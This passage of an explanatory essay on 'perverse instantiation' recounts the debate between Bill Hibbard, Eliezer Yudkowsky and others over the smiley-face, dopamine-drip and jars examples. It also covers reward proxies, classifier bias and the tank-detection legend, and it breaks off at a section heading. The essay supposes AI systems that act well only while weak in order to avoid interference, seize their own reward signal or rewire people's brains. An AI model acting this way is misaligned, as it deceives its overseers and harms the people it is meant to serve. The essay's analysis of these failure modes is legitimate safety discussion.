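# Smiley faces, dopamine drips and the AI nanny: what the examples of perverse goal instantiation were meant to show

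## The examples, the people and the question between them

Perverse instantiation is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for a failure in which an artificial intelligence (AI) achieves the goal its programmers gave it in a way that violates their intentions. Most people who know the idea know it through an example, and much of the early debate relied on four examples.

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's smiley-face case, the designers reward a machine for human smiles, and once it has the power, it covers the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. In Gary Marcus's dopamine-drip case, a computer programmed to maximize human pleasure puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical that popular writing links with pleasure. In Luke Muehlhauser's jars case, a machine with the goal of maximizing human happiness finds it easier to rewire our brains so that we are happiest sitting quietly in jars than to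 build a world that would please the brains we have now. In Bostrom's own case, a machine with the goal of making us smile paralyses our facial muscles into permanent grins.

All four machines are superintelligences, meaning minds far more capable than any human across nearly all fields. They would have to be to overcome human resistance. Yet each of them does something that any child would call a mistake. Can a machine be that intelligent and still make such a mistake? Bill Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, thought the smiley-face case was a plain contradiction, because it needs an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a tiny smiley from a human face. Richard Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, made a similar objection to the drip and the jars. He wrote that most of us would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed bottling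 humanity for its own happiness, so it is odd to call a machine superintelligent when it proposes the same thing.

Yudkowsky and those who sided with him replied to the critics that the people who wrote the goal made the mistake, not the machine, which very skillfully carries out what they wrote.

If the critics are right, a machine intelligent enough to be dangerous would not fail in this way. Loosemore even predicted that a badly designed one would notice the fault and redesign itself. If the defenders are right, extra intelligence gives the machine more ways to reach its goal but does not change the goal.

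### The people, from 2001 to 2015

The argument began with *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), a column Hibbard wrote for *Computer Graphics*, a magazine that normally covered visualization. Hibbard worked at the Space Science and Engineering Center of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had recently told a graphics conference to expect intelligent machines in about thirty years. Hibbard thought a hundred years more likely, and asked how to make such machines safe. He distrusted fixed laws like those Isaac Asimov wrote for his fictional robots, because laws are ambiguous and a very clever machine might look for loopholes as a lawyer would. He wanted to give machines emotions. Simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and engineers would then build that ability into more powerful machines as their source of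 reward.

In the same column, Hibbard cautioned against reducing a machine's values to a single number such as average human happiness, because that might reward behaviour that caused the deaths of unhappy people. Later readers tend to overlook this warning. It describes a perverse instantiation, though not by that name, thirteen years before Bostrom's book, and Hibbard went on to become the first critic of the smiley-face case. His book-length treatment, *Super-Intelligent Machines*, followed in 2002.

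The first clash came in May 2003 on AGI and SL4, two mailing lists for people interested in human-level AI. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) attacked the safety guidelines of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit where Yudkowsky was a research fellow. His main complaint was political. He argued that corporations and governments would own the most powerful AIs and give them their own values, profit and power respectively, so only regulation could protect everybody else. He also objected that the guidelines did not rigorously define words such as "good" and "mistaken".

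Yudkowsky (2003) answered within a day. He wrote that few people want to destroy the world on purpose, and that the danger was somebody doing it by accident, by getting the definitions wrong and building an AI that did something other than what they expected. He conceded that his own theory was incomplete. But he thought it was beside the point to fight over whose values the AI should have while nobody knew how to give it any values reliably.

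An early version of the smiley-face case, with dolls in place of pictures, existed by the end of May 2003. Yudkowsky objected that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy a definition of happiness based on facial expressions, voices and body language. Hibbard replied on 30 May that an intelligent mind builds a model of the world, and that its model would connect human happiness with family, food, freedom and worthwhile work. He added that his own model of the world did not for a second suggest replacing his wife with a doll and a tape recording. Loosemore later dated the debate from 2006, but this earlier exchange already contained most of what the two men went on to disagree about.

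In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection that Bostrom was editing with Milan Ćirković. The draft used Hibbard's 2001 proposal as its example of a technical failure, with molecular smiley faces in place of the mannequins. Hibbard (2006) wrote to the lists on 5 June, complaining that Yudkowsky had conflated Hibbard's idea with a failed neural-network experiment by the US Army, had assumed an incompetent version of it, and had criticized a 2001 proposal that Hibbard had since replaced. Hibbard was still replying on 15 June, and he also put his case on his own web page, the *Reply to AIRisk*, which contains the charge of contradiction. Oxford University Press published the book in 2008, and the chapter still included the smiley faces.

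Yudkowsky returned to the quarrel in a 2011 conference paper. That year Muehlhauser, who was about to become the Singularity Institute's executive director, first published the list of questions and answers that contains the jars case. The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, and later literature mostly uses that name when referring to the list.

Marcus brought the subject to a much wider public. He was a professor of psychology at New York University, and his essay "Moral Machines" appeared on the *New Yorker*'s website in November 2012. According to The Week's *Can computer programmers account for morality?*, the essay was mainly about self-driving cars and the split-second choices they would face, such as what to do when a school bus carrying forty children swerves into the car's path on a bridge. Marcus mentioned the dopamine drip only in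 passing, in a sentence Loosemore quotes, where an all-powerful computer "might consign us all to an intravenous dopamine drip". He went on to compare such machines to the genie that grants what we asked for and not what we desire.

Loosemore, an AI researcher, first attacked this kind of example in a short essay about "dumb superintelligence". Rob Bensinger, who contributed to LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky founded, replied in 2013 that a superintelligence might fully understand what its makers had meant and still not have the goal of doing it. Loosemore objected that Bensinger was answering an argument he had not made.

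Loosemore, then at Wells College in Aurora, New York, set out his own argument at length in a paper for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), held at Stanford University on 24–26 March 2014. In it he challenges the drip, the jars and the smiley faces together, and traces all three to one assumption about how a machine treats its own conclusions. A revised version appeared on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) that July, and a longer one, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, appeared on LessWrong around 2015.

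Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in 2014, some months after the Stanford symposium. The book gave the debate the term "perverse instantiation" and the make-us-smile case. Loosemore's March paper came before the book, so it was not a reply to Bostrom's argument there.

Loosemore uses "Nanny" in his title for a machine that looks after people against their will. Readers may confuse it with Ben Goertzel's "AI Nanny", a proposal to build a moderately superhuman AI that would watch over the world and delay full superintelligence until people understood it better, especially since Goertzel and Loosemore wrote a book chapter together in 2012, on a different question.

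### What was written and what was wanted

A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. Someone saving for a house may work hard for money without valuing money for its own sake. In the jars example, the jars are also just a means, and the machine would stop using them if it found a more efficient way to make people happy.

Writers in this debate usually express the final goal as a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number. A higher number means that the system ranks the outcome higher. Call the rule U. The system seldom knows for certain what an action will lead to, so it weighs each outcome by how likely it is, and picks the action with the highest expected U:

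chosen action = the action a that maximizes Σₒ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here o is a possible outcome, and P(o | a) is the probability the system gives o if it takes action a. For every action, the system multiplies each outcome's number by its probability and adds up the results.

In the formula, a more intelligent system has more accurate probabilities and thinks of more actions to compare. Neither improvement changes U, so the defenders see no contradiction between great ability and a foolish-looking goal. Their opponents do not dispute the arithmetic. Hibbard himself described motives and means as separate parts of a machine, but he expected learning to turn a few simple values into a rich set, much as a baby's response to warmth and milk grows into love for its mother. Loosemore doubts that anybody could build a working general intelligence around such a formula, and points out that nobody had.

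Let V be a second rule, which scores outcomes by what the designers wanted. V does not appear in the formula because nobody has managed to write it down. If somebody had, they would have used it as U. Designers therefore often use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want. For example, a camera can record smiles but cannot directly measure happiness.

To count smiles, a machine needs a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new cases into categories. In one version that Yudkowsky considered, and that Loosemore summarizes, people label a large number of images "happiness" or "not happiness", and a neural network learns to sort them. After that it will put any image whatever into one category or the other, including images unlike anything in its training. Hibbard's 2001 design joined a step of this kind to reinforcement learning, in which a system comes to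 repeat whatever earns it reward. The trained recognizer hands out the reward, so its verdicts do the work of U. (Strictly, a system that learned from rewards need not contain an explicit U that it calculates with. The examples mostly treat it as though it did.)

The critics' remarks about telling smileys from faces do not apply to the drip and the jars, because there the goal is pleasure or happiness itself, without smiles as a proxy. The people in the jars may be as happy as the machine predicts, but V is still low because the designers wanted people to have more in their lives than a pleasant feeling, and to have some say in how they got it.

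A perverse instantiation, in these terms, is an outcome with high U and low V that the system brings about because U is high. *Perverse instantiation*, Pablo's entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, which cites Bostrom's book, describes it as satisfying an AI's goals in ways contrary to its programmers' intentions. In the cases discussed here, the program runs exactly as written. The definition excludes ordinary malfunctions, such as a smile-counting machine crashing or miscounting because of a loose wire, which may leave both U and V low.

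An example with invented numbers shows how the gap can stay hidden. Suppose that U measures how much people smile, on a scale from 0 to 100, and that the machine chooses the plan with the higher expected U. One plan is to improve people's lives, which has a 90 per cent chance of bringing U to 70 and otherwise leaves it at 40, for an expected U of 67. The other is to act on their faces directly, which brings U to 100 if it works and to 0 if people stop it. While the machine is weak, the second plan might have a 10 per cent chance of success and an expected U of only 10, so the machine improves lives and its designers are delighted. If the machine becomes powerful enough to raise that chance to 80 per cent, the second plan's expected U rises to 80 and the machine switches to it, even though U is still defined the same way.

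Yudkowsky had made this point about the mannequins in 2003, when he argued that the machine would appear to work until it was physically able to replace people with dolls. If he was right, good behaviour in a weak machine is poor evidence of what a strong one with the same goal would do, because U and V lead to the same plan until the machine can carry out a different one.

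## Rewarding a machine for human happiness: how the smiley faces come about

In a 2001 column, Hibbard set out a plan that he thought would make superintelligent machines safe. The smiley faces come from one part of that plan, though he never proposed a machine that simply counts smiles. Yudkowsky took that part, imagined a machine that could reach its goal by any route, and asked which route it would take.

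### Emotions instead of laws

In *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines* (2002), Hibbard estimated that a human can know about 200 people well and expected machines to know billions. He saw the threat to humans in that difference. In the 2001 column, he predicted that we would understand such a machine's mind about as well as our pets understand ours. If so, nobody could check its decisions one by one, and whatever kept it safe would have to be there from the start.

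The best-known safeguard of that kind was Asimov's Laws of Robotics, from 1942. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with that rule, and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the first two rules. Hibbard objected that somebody has to judge how such laws apply, as judges do with human laws. He compared the laws to expert systems, which are programs that follow fixed rules, and thought neither approach works.

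Hibbard's alternative started from how animals learn. An animal repeats behaviour that leads to food and avoids behaviour that leads to pain, so its basic values shape everything it learns later. In humans we call such values emotions. Engineers can choose a machine's emotions, and Hibbard wanted them to choose love, by which he meant wanting people to be happy and prosper. He told Yudkowsky in June 2006 that he thought it better to design motives that produce safe behaviour than to constrain behaviour with rules.

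The trained recognizer of faces, voices and body language supplies these values. Engineers "hard-wire" it into the more intelligent machines, which receive positive reinforcement when people are happy and negative reinforcement when they are unhappy. Hibbard did not say which learning method the recognizer would use.

Hibbard also wanted the machines to look ahead. Investors already used learning programs to predict the prices of securities, and he thought a machine could similarly learn to predict human happiness and treat the predictions as part of its values. It could do the same with measures of the quality of life, such as health and wealth. He ruled out any values that served the machine's own interests. He was already thinking about how a well-meant reward could go wrong. He worried that a machine that valued our company might force itself on us when we preferred to be alone, so he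 suggested rewarding it when we wanted to be with it, so that it would try to attract us instead.

### The drug and the mannequins

Yudkowsky first attacked the idea in May 2003. His criticism covered all three signals, which experts on human behaviour would train the machine to recognize. In his message, as quoted in Hibbard's reply, Yudkowsky said the machine could produce these signals with a euphoria drug, which he called "euphoride", or with the tiny mannequins.

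The drug and the mannequins go wrong in different ways. People on the drug are real people with cheerful faces and voices, so a detector that picked up all their signals would be working correctly. A detector that accepted a mannequin would be counting as human happiness something its designers never had in mind. Yudkowsky put both examples in one sentence without distinguishing them, and for years afterwards most of the argument was about the mannequins and their successors.

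He gave two reasons why the machine might seem safe at first. It would be physically weak early on, and it might calculate that it would lose the fight if it tried to replace people.

In his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky replaced the mannequins with pictures. The book's editors had asked for named people who held the views he was criticizing, and he told Hibbard that he chose the 2001 column because he wanted a journal citation. In the August 2006 draft, Yudkowsky (2006) quoted Hibbard's paragraph with all three signals in it, stopping one sentence before Hibbard mentions health and wealth. But his description of what would go wrong mentioned only faces. He asked whether a neural network that had learned to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same category as a human smile, and whether a superintelligence that got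 its values from that network would then cover the galaxy with such pictures.

A reader who knows only the rebuttal will therefore think that Hibbard wanted to reward smiles, which is unfair to him. But the omission of voices and gestures doesn't matter much, because a machine that can build pictures out of molecules can presumably also build something that moves and talks. The 2003 example of mannequins already covered that case.

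### From labelled pictures to a galaxy of smileys

Yudkowsky's essay *Magical Categories* (August 2008) gives the fullest account of how this would happen. People first collect pictures and label them. In his toy example, they mark three pictures of smiles with a plus and eight pictures of frowns, cats, a boat and a car with a minus. A learning program then looks for a rule that reproduces all of these labels.

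But a huge number of rules will do this. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, each either black or white, so there are N = 2^65536 possible images. A category either includes or excludes each possible image, so there are 2^N possible categories. Each new labelled image eliminates half of the remaining categories, so after m different images, 2^(N − m) are left.

A black-and-white image of two pixels by two, for example, has only 16 possible versions, which makes 2^16 = 65,536 possible categories. If people label ten of the 16 images, 2^6 = 64 categories agree with every label. Each of the six unlabelled images is included in 32 of those categories and left out of the other 32, so the labels alone give no information about whether it belongs.

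Real programs do classify new images, often correctly, because they favour some categories over others before they receive any data. This preference, which might be for simple rules, is called inductive bias. The arithmetic therefore proves only that the labels leave open whether a molecular smiley face counts as a smile, and that the program's bias decides the matter. Yudkowsky worried that this bias might not match what the designers had in mind.

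In his example the machine grows into a superintelligence and meets new things, among them a fourth smile, galaxies, nanofactories (factories that build with molecules) and two molecular smiley faces. A rule that accepts only the smile fits all the original labels, but so does a rule that also accepts the smiley faces.

The first rule seems obviously right to a person, and Yudkowsky thought this was because we know what we want the machine for. If the same person were sorting paintings, they might well agree that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint. His harder example was Terri Schiavo, an American woman whose family fought in court over her life support. A machine could not learn from any collection of pictures of living and dead ancient Greeks whether switching off the equipment would be murder, because nobody in ancient Greece lived in that condition and the people labelling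 the pictures would never have had to think about it.

Yudkowsky argued in his letter to Hibbard that the designers could not count on correcting the machine when it got a case wrong, because the case would not come up in time. A weak machine can get smiles only by doing things that please people. It cannot make molecular smiley faces, so nobody gets the chance to label one "not a smile". Once the machine has its own nanotechnology, it can make anything it classifies as a smile. The designers will frown then, but the vast number of smiley faces will far outweigh their frowns in the machine's reward.

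That last step assumes that the reward keeps growing with the number of smiles. If it does, tiny smiles earn more reward, because the same material makes more of them. Hibbard's column contains no such formula, and he had warned against reducing a machine's values to one number. If the reward stopped growing once every living person was smiling, the machine would have much less reason to use up a galaxy, though it might still accept a picture in place of a person.

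A commenter under *Magical Categories* noticed another consequence of a reward that keeps adding up. The few smiles a weak machine could get from its programmers would be worth almost nothing compared with those it could make later. A machine that understood this would behave well mainly to keep the programmers from interfering. This is close to the second of Yudkowsky's 2003 reasons, that the machine waits because it would lose a fight, and the programmers would see the same good behaviour in either case.

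### The tanks in the forest

Yudkowsky illustrated the argument with a story about the US Army. Researchers wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, so they took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained the network on half of each set and tested it on the rest, which it sorted perfectly. When the Pentagon tried the network on its own photographs, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

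The test in the story was useless because the test photographs had the same accidental pattern as the training photographs, so a network that had learned the wrong thing could pass. Yudkowsky argued that every test of the young smile-loving machine would have the same flaw, because it would take place in a world without molecular smiley faces.

He wrote in *Magical Categories* that the story "might or might not be fact". According to a note in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, a 2012 reprint of material from the chapter, it may be apocryphal, and he could not find a first-hand report. In a comment published with the reprint, the philosopher Colin Allen recalled hearing the story more than 25 years earlier and said he did not think repeating it taught anybody much.

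The tank story is almost certainly a legend. Gwern Branwen's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects dozens of versions, which disagree about nearly everything, including the decade, the country, the kind of tank and whether the tanks were photographed in sun or cloud. One man remembered hearing it in 1984 with pigeons in place of the neural network. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart published an early full version in 1992 and called it a legend. Jeff Kaufman noticed in *Detecting Tanks* that Hubert told it again in a book, in almost the same words, but left out the word "legend".

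The most likely source is a question from the audience. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin described it in a 2013 email to Yudkowsky, which appears under the LessWrong post *Machine learning and unintended consequences*. He wrote that he had attended a talk in Los Angeles about 50 years earlier on training a network to find tanks, and had suggested at the end that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He did not claim that anybody ever found out whether he was right.

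Branwen thinks the talk was probably about work that Laveen Kanal and Neal Randall did for the Army at the company Philco-Ford in the early 1960s. Kanal later recalled that their method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Their group also processed its images in a way that removed differences in overall brightness, the thing Fredkin suspected. Branwen is guessing at the link between Fredkin's talk and this project, but no one has found evidence that the Army's network failed.

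Losing the story does not weaken the argument much, because the effect it describes is real, though usually milder than in the story. Branwen cites a 2011 study by Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros, in which a program learned to recognize cars from one collection of photographs and its accuracy fell from 57 to 36 per cent on another. That is a serious drop, but the program had still learned something about cars.

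The smile case is also harder in one respect than the tank story, in which the Pentagon's photographers were not trying to fool the network. A machine rewarded for whatever its detector accepts will search for the things that score highest, and that search is a good way to find any mistake in the detector. A detector could do very well on ordinary photographs from all over the world and still fail on the things this search finds.

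### Why he called it a technical failure

In the chapter, Yudkowsky distinguished technical failures from philosophical ones. A technical failure happens when code doesn't do what its programmers expect, even though it "faithfully executes as you programmed it". The smile detector and the machine guided by it both run correctly, but the programmers are wrong about what the detector will accept.

His example of a philosophical failure was a programmer who builds an AI to bring about communism, or any other favourite political system, in the belief that it will make people happy. That belief is a prediction, and a good reasoner can correct its makers' wrong predictions. For example, an AI built before Copernicus could still have worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun. But this programmer has made the political system itself the goal, so the AI would go on building it even after learning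 that the system made people miserable.

Hibbard did not make that mistake. He wanted people to be happy, and he left the machine free to learn how to make them happy. In the chapter, Yudkowsky objected that the code would not do what Hibbard wanted.

### A perfect smile detector

Near the end of *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky dropped the assumption that the detector makes mistakes. He supposed that the machine classified as smiles all the human expressions Hibbard would call smiles, and nothing else. The machine would still please its programmers while it was weak, but once it was powerful enough, it would "rip off your face, wire it into a permanent smile, and start xeroxing".

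This machine can tell real faces from pictures. It makes as many smiling human faces as it can, and the smiles are real by Hibbard's own standard. Hibbard returned to this point in the 2011 conference paper, but the point is much less famous than the smiley faces, perhaps because the chapter that made them famous does not apply it to smiles.

The two arguments are about different faults. Suppose that U, from the previous section, counts the things the machine accepts as smiles. U goes wrong with the molecular smiley faces because the machine accepts things that are not smiles. With the copied faces, U counts smiles perfectly, but the result is still terrible by V because the designers wanted smiles only as a sign that people were happy. More pictures, better labels or a better learning method might fix the detector in the first case, but they would not help in the second, where Yudkowsky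 assumes a detector that cannot be improved.

"Technical failure" is also a doubtful name for the copied faces. The detector does what the programmers think it does. Their mistake was to make smiles the goal, and this fits Allen's description of a philosophical failure, in his comment on the reprint, as choosing the wrong target. If the failure counted as technical because the programmers expected the whole machine to make people happy and it does not, nearly every badly chosen goal would count as a technical failure.

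Hibbard had found a case of this kind himself in 2001, when he warned against rewarding average happiness. Suppose three people score 90, 80 and 10 on a perfectly accurate measure of happiness. Their average is 60. If the unhappiest person dies, the average rises to 85, so a machine rewarded for a high average would have a reason to let that person die.

The critics mostly answered the argument about the detector. Hibbard's main reply was that a superintelligence would recognize human expressions better than we do. Even if true, that would only give us the perfect detector. Loosemore introduced the dispute by quoting the passage about the neural network and the tiny smiley face. Yudkowsky is partly to blame, because he centred the example on the bad detector and gave the perfect one only a few sentences.

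Hibbard has a better answer to the copied faces, though he did not offer it as one. His column asked for machines that valued predictions of people's future happiness, and in 2003 he described a machine that would learn to connect happiness with family, freedom and friends. Copying faces would not help a machine that valued the long-term happiness of living people. It might still give them euphoride, if the drug never wore off and happiness meant only how people felt.

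## Hibbard's charge of contradiction and how it was answered

Hibbard's charge that the smiley-face case contradicts itself arose from public letters he exchanged with Yudkowsky over ten days in June 2006. Yudkowsky replied that the machine could easily distinguish a tiny picture from a human face but might still classify both as smiles.

### Three complaints

Yudkowsky had posted a draft of his chapter and asked readers to point out any gross mistakes. On 5 June Hibbard replied with three objections. First, Yudkowsky quoted the 2001 plan and moved directly to the Army's tank network, though Hibbard had never said that his machine would recognize happiness with such a network. Second, Hibbard objected that Yudkowsky assumed bad engineering. He wrote that anybody able to build a superintelligence could also build a recognizer of faces, voices and body language more accurate than people are,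 and that molecular smileys would not fool it. Third, he had published a better plan in 2004 and wanted Yudkowsky to criticize that one.

Hibbard described the newer plan in a few paragraphs of a short symposium paper, *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*. It divides the machine's learning into two layers. A recognition layer learns which things are human and when they are happy, and it receives reward when the people it already recognizes agree with it. An action layer learns what to do in the world, and it receives reward when people are happy according to the recognition layer. In the 2001 plan, engineers trained the recognizer once and then left it unchanged, but in this one it never stops learning. Hibbard made the change because he expected intelligent machines to transform the world, which would make an unchanging recognizer out of date.

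The same paper has a defence against short-lived pleasures. Reinforcement learners usually have a setting, written γ, between 0 and 1, and a reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γ^t of its full size. Suppose a drug gives someone 10 units of happiness now and costs them one unit at every later step. The machine's total is then

10 − (γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = 10 − γ/(1 − γ).

The total is 9 when γ is 0.5, so the machine hands out the drug, but it is −89 when γ is 0.99, so the machine withholds it. Hibbard wanted powerful machines to give long-term consequences this kind of weight.

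He also wanted the machine to keep counting people after they died, at the lowest possible happiness. In the earlier example of three people who score 90, 80 and 10, the unhappiest person's death raised the average from 60 to 85. If the dead person still counts as 0, the average falls to about 57, and the machine no longer gains from the death.

Yudkowsky replied on 6 June that he saw no relevant difference between the two plans. He said he had told the tank story to illustrate a general weakness of learning from labelled examples, and that Hibbard had not described any method without that weakness. He added that a tank-detecting network as big as a galaxy would have made the same mistake, since the result was foolish only by comparison with what the programmers had wanted.

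### A failure of intelligence or of friendliness

On 7 June Hibbard asked Yudkowsky whether he was claiming that reinforcement learning could never produce real intelligence, or that it could, but the intelligent machine would be "unfriendly", Yudkowsky's term for one that is bad for us. Hibbard thought the tank network was just unintelligent. He thought the smiley-face machine was an unfair mixture, highly intelligent in general but absurdly unintelligent in the one part that recognizes people.

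Hibbard wrote that Yudkowsky should start from a strong design if he wanted to show that an intelligent machine would be unfriendly, and listed six conditions for such a design. The machine recognizes people and their emotions as accurately as any human does, and keeps relearning how. It counts the dead as maximally unhappy. It combines people's happiness, perhaps by averaging, so that it gains nothing just by changing the number of people. It gives unhappiness more weight than happiness. It has a model of what makes each person happy in the long run, and another of how people affect one another's happiness.

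Yudkowsky dismissed the list as rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic and did not go through it. He could have given a better answer, because the list does have a flaw. Adding people does not in itself raise an average, but it does if the new people are happier than the rest. If the machine adds 97 new people who score 100 to three whose average is 60, the average rises to 98.8 without anyone's life improving. Hibbard fixed this flaw himself six years later.

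Yudkowsky answered the question on 12 June, saying that he was talking about friendliness. He also admitted that he did not think reinforcement learning was enough for intelligence. Three days later, Hibbard used this admission against him, arguing that a machine that isn't intelligent isn't a threat, so Yudkowsky had no reason to worry about whether it was friendly.

This is a neat point, but it doesn't answer the objection to Hibbard's plan. Hibbard believed that reinforcement learning would produce a superintelligence, and Yudkowsky was asking what would happen if Hibbard was right. Yudkowsky could doubt that the method would work and still argue that the outcome would be bad if it did.

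The charge of contradiction draws on the natural thought that a machine so intelligent would surely see that its designers hadn't meant pictures. Yudkowsky replied, in the letter of 6 June and again in the chapter, that the machine is the code, and there is no separate intelligent machine to look the code over and hand it back if it is wrong. He argued that the machine will care what its designers meant only if somebody writes code that makes it care.

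Programmers joke about an instruction called DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean". In the draft of 31 August 2006, Yudkowsky warned that even a machine with such an instruction could go wrong. If someone defined the instruction as making the programmers as satisfied as possible with the code, a superintelligence might rewrite their brains to make them satisfied. He did not claim that this had to happen. Hibbard eventually found the same fault in his own plan.

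### Telling things apart and sorting them

Hibbard had called it trivial to tell a smiley from a face. Yudkowsky agreed in his letter of 12 June, but argued that this was the wrong ability to ask about.

Discriminating between two pictures means finding that they differ. A computer stores each picture as a string of ones and zeros, so it only has to compare the strings, which even the tank network in the story could do. Classifying the pictures means putting each one on the plus side or the minus side, and the pictures alone do not determine which side they belong on. As Yudkowsky put it, a picture of a tank has no little tag inside it marking it as a good example.

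He made the point by reversing the tank story. Suppose the researchers had wanted to detect the weather all along. They use the same photographs and labels, with a slightly different learning method, and find to their dismay that the network has learned to spot tanks. They would call that network stupid too, even though it does exactly what the other researchers wanted. Whether a network looks stupid therefore depends on what the researchers were trying to detect.

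Yudkowsky then gave an example with lists of pictures, a version of which reappeared in *Magical Categories* two years later. The training set in the letter has three human smiles marked plus, and six dogs, three cats, two boats and a car marked minus. The machine grows up and meets 18 new things. Here are two ways it could sort them:

| New things | What the designers want | What the machine might do |
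|---|---|---|
| 2 human smiles | plus | plus |
| 3 molecular smileys | minus | plus |
| 3 dogs, 3 cats, 2 boats | minus | minus |
| 3 galaxies, 2 nanofactories | minus | minus |

None of the 18 new things was in the training set, so both columns fit it perfectly, as does every other way of sorting them. There are 2^18 = 262,144 ways in total, including one that accepts the galaxies and rejects the smiles. With the 256-by-256 images of *Magical Categories*, the number of possible categories is 2^(2^65536). A faster computer can search more of these categories, but the labels still can't rule out any category that agrees with all of them.

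Yudkowsky concluded that the designers must put additional information into the machine before it starts. The labels are meant to supply it, but the tank story shows how they can fall short.

The letter's training set is even weaker than his argument required. It contains no frowns, so a machine that accepted every human face, however miserable, would also fit the labels. By 2008 Yudkowsky had replaced the dogs with frowns, which rules out such a machine. Hibbard could fairly say that designers would rule out smileys in the same way. On the web page where he published his reply, he pointed out that even simple neural networks can be trained to tell smileys from human faces.

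A few smileys labelled as negative examples would indeed rule out smileys, but not necessarily a tiny, very realistic sculpture of a face, which Yudkowsky mentions in the 2008 essay. Each new label helps with the cases it resembles, and the designers have to think of those cases before the machine finds them.

Hibbard could have given a better reply, which is that a machine able to take over a galaxy must be extremely good at forming useful categories, or it could not predict anything. Such a machine would surely put a living person and a scrap of smile-shaped carbon in separate categories, because they behave so differently. But it would also have a category for everything smile-shaped, since it would know that people group those things together when they talk about drawings and emoticons. The three plus signs in its training set would fit either category, even though it would understand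 both perfectly.

### A reward for agreeing with people

In his letter of 15 June, Hibbard made a stronger argument. He accepted Yudkowsky's wording, that the machine must classify as humans do, and said that it would. He reasoned that people agree about most classifications, since otherwise they could never understand each other, and that they agree almost unanimously that a molecular smiley is not a human. An intelligent enough machine, rewarded for agreeing with people, would learn to classify as they do. He admitted that people disagree about some cases, and claimed only that the machine would follow the consensus where there was one.

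This answers the point about the training set. A machine built on the 2004 plan could show people a molecular smiley and ask what to do with it, rather than having to guess from 15 old labels.

Hibbard also offered a less convincing reason to expect success. He reasoned that humans are reinforcement learners and agree with one another, so a superintelligent reinforcement learner would classify within the range of human opinion. But in his 2004 paper he had followed the computer scientist Eric Baum in saying that evolution gave human brains biases about the world before they learn anything, and that researchers would have to give an artificial brain its biases. People agree partly because they share these evolved biases, which a machine might lack. They are the kind of additional information that Yudkowsky said somebody would have to put in.

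The bigger difficulty is the reward, because agreement has to reach the machine as some kind of signal. In his letter of 12 June, Yudkowsky had already asked what would stop the machine from making the signal itself, and imagined tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" Hibbard quoted this passage in his reply, but answered it only by repeating that he had never proposed neural networks. In 2008 Yudkowsky added that the machine might end up copying things that looked to it like programmers calling hydrogen atoms happy, because hydrogen atoms are easy to make.

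The 2004 plan needs a way to determine what counts as agreement. If the engineers fix the definition, they have a fixed recognizer like that of 2001, except that it recognizes agreement instead of happiness. If the machine learns what agreement is, it needs a reward for learning it correctly, and in the 2004 plan that reward is more agreement. The plan also gives a say to whatever the machine currently recognizes as human. If it recognizes 100 people and then mistakenly recognizes 900 speakers as human too, the speakers could give it 90 per cent agreement on anything, including whether speakers are people.

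Hibbard might have replied that the 100 real people would object to the speakers while they still had all the votes. Their objections would work as long as the machine depended on them. Agreement is a better thing to reward than smiles because people can use it to correct the machine, which they can't do with smiles. But agreement is still a proxy, and a powerful machine whose only goal is the signal doesn't need people to produce it.

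### Pleasure centres

On 7 June, the day Hibbard posted his six conditions, another subscriber to the SL4 list, Robin Lee Powell, objected that they allowed the machine to find the pleasure centres in people's brains and leave them switched on. The machine could do this without making any mistake about who is human or what a smile is.

Hibbard replied that he had dealt with this in a 2005 paper. Psychologists distinguish pleasure from eudaimonic well-being, which roughly means living well, and he wanted the machine to go by people's expressions of long-term life satisfaction. Powell answered that keeping someone's pleasure centres on permanently would count as long-term life satisfaction, and that if it didn't, the machine could find the "satisfaction centers" and switch those on instead.

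Hibbard then described satisfied people as active and sociable, with love in their lives and meaningful work, and as enjoying intelligent conversation. He argued that nobody would see this in a person lying still with their pleasure centres switched on, and that the superintelligence would recognize satisfaction as well as we do. He asked why it would do something to people that Powell could clearly see they would not want.

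Powell answered that he cared about what people say they want, while Hibbard's machine cared only about what makes them happy. Hibbard said that people express their emotions partly through what they say and the whole way they live, so the machine would take these into account. He expected that a machine with enough sympathy for everyone would develop morals through dealing with people, as he thought humans do.

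His answer works against the crude version of the objection, because a machine that looks for love, work and conversation would find none of them in a row of motionless bodies. It is weaker against the example of the satisfaction centres. Suppose the machine alters people so that they adore whoever is nearest, find any task meaningful and never tire of the same conversation. They would say they were satisfied and live like satisfied people, so the machine would be doing very well by the signs Hibbard listed.

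### The concession of 2012

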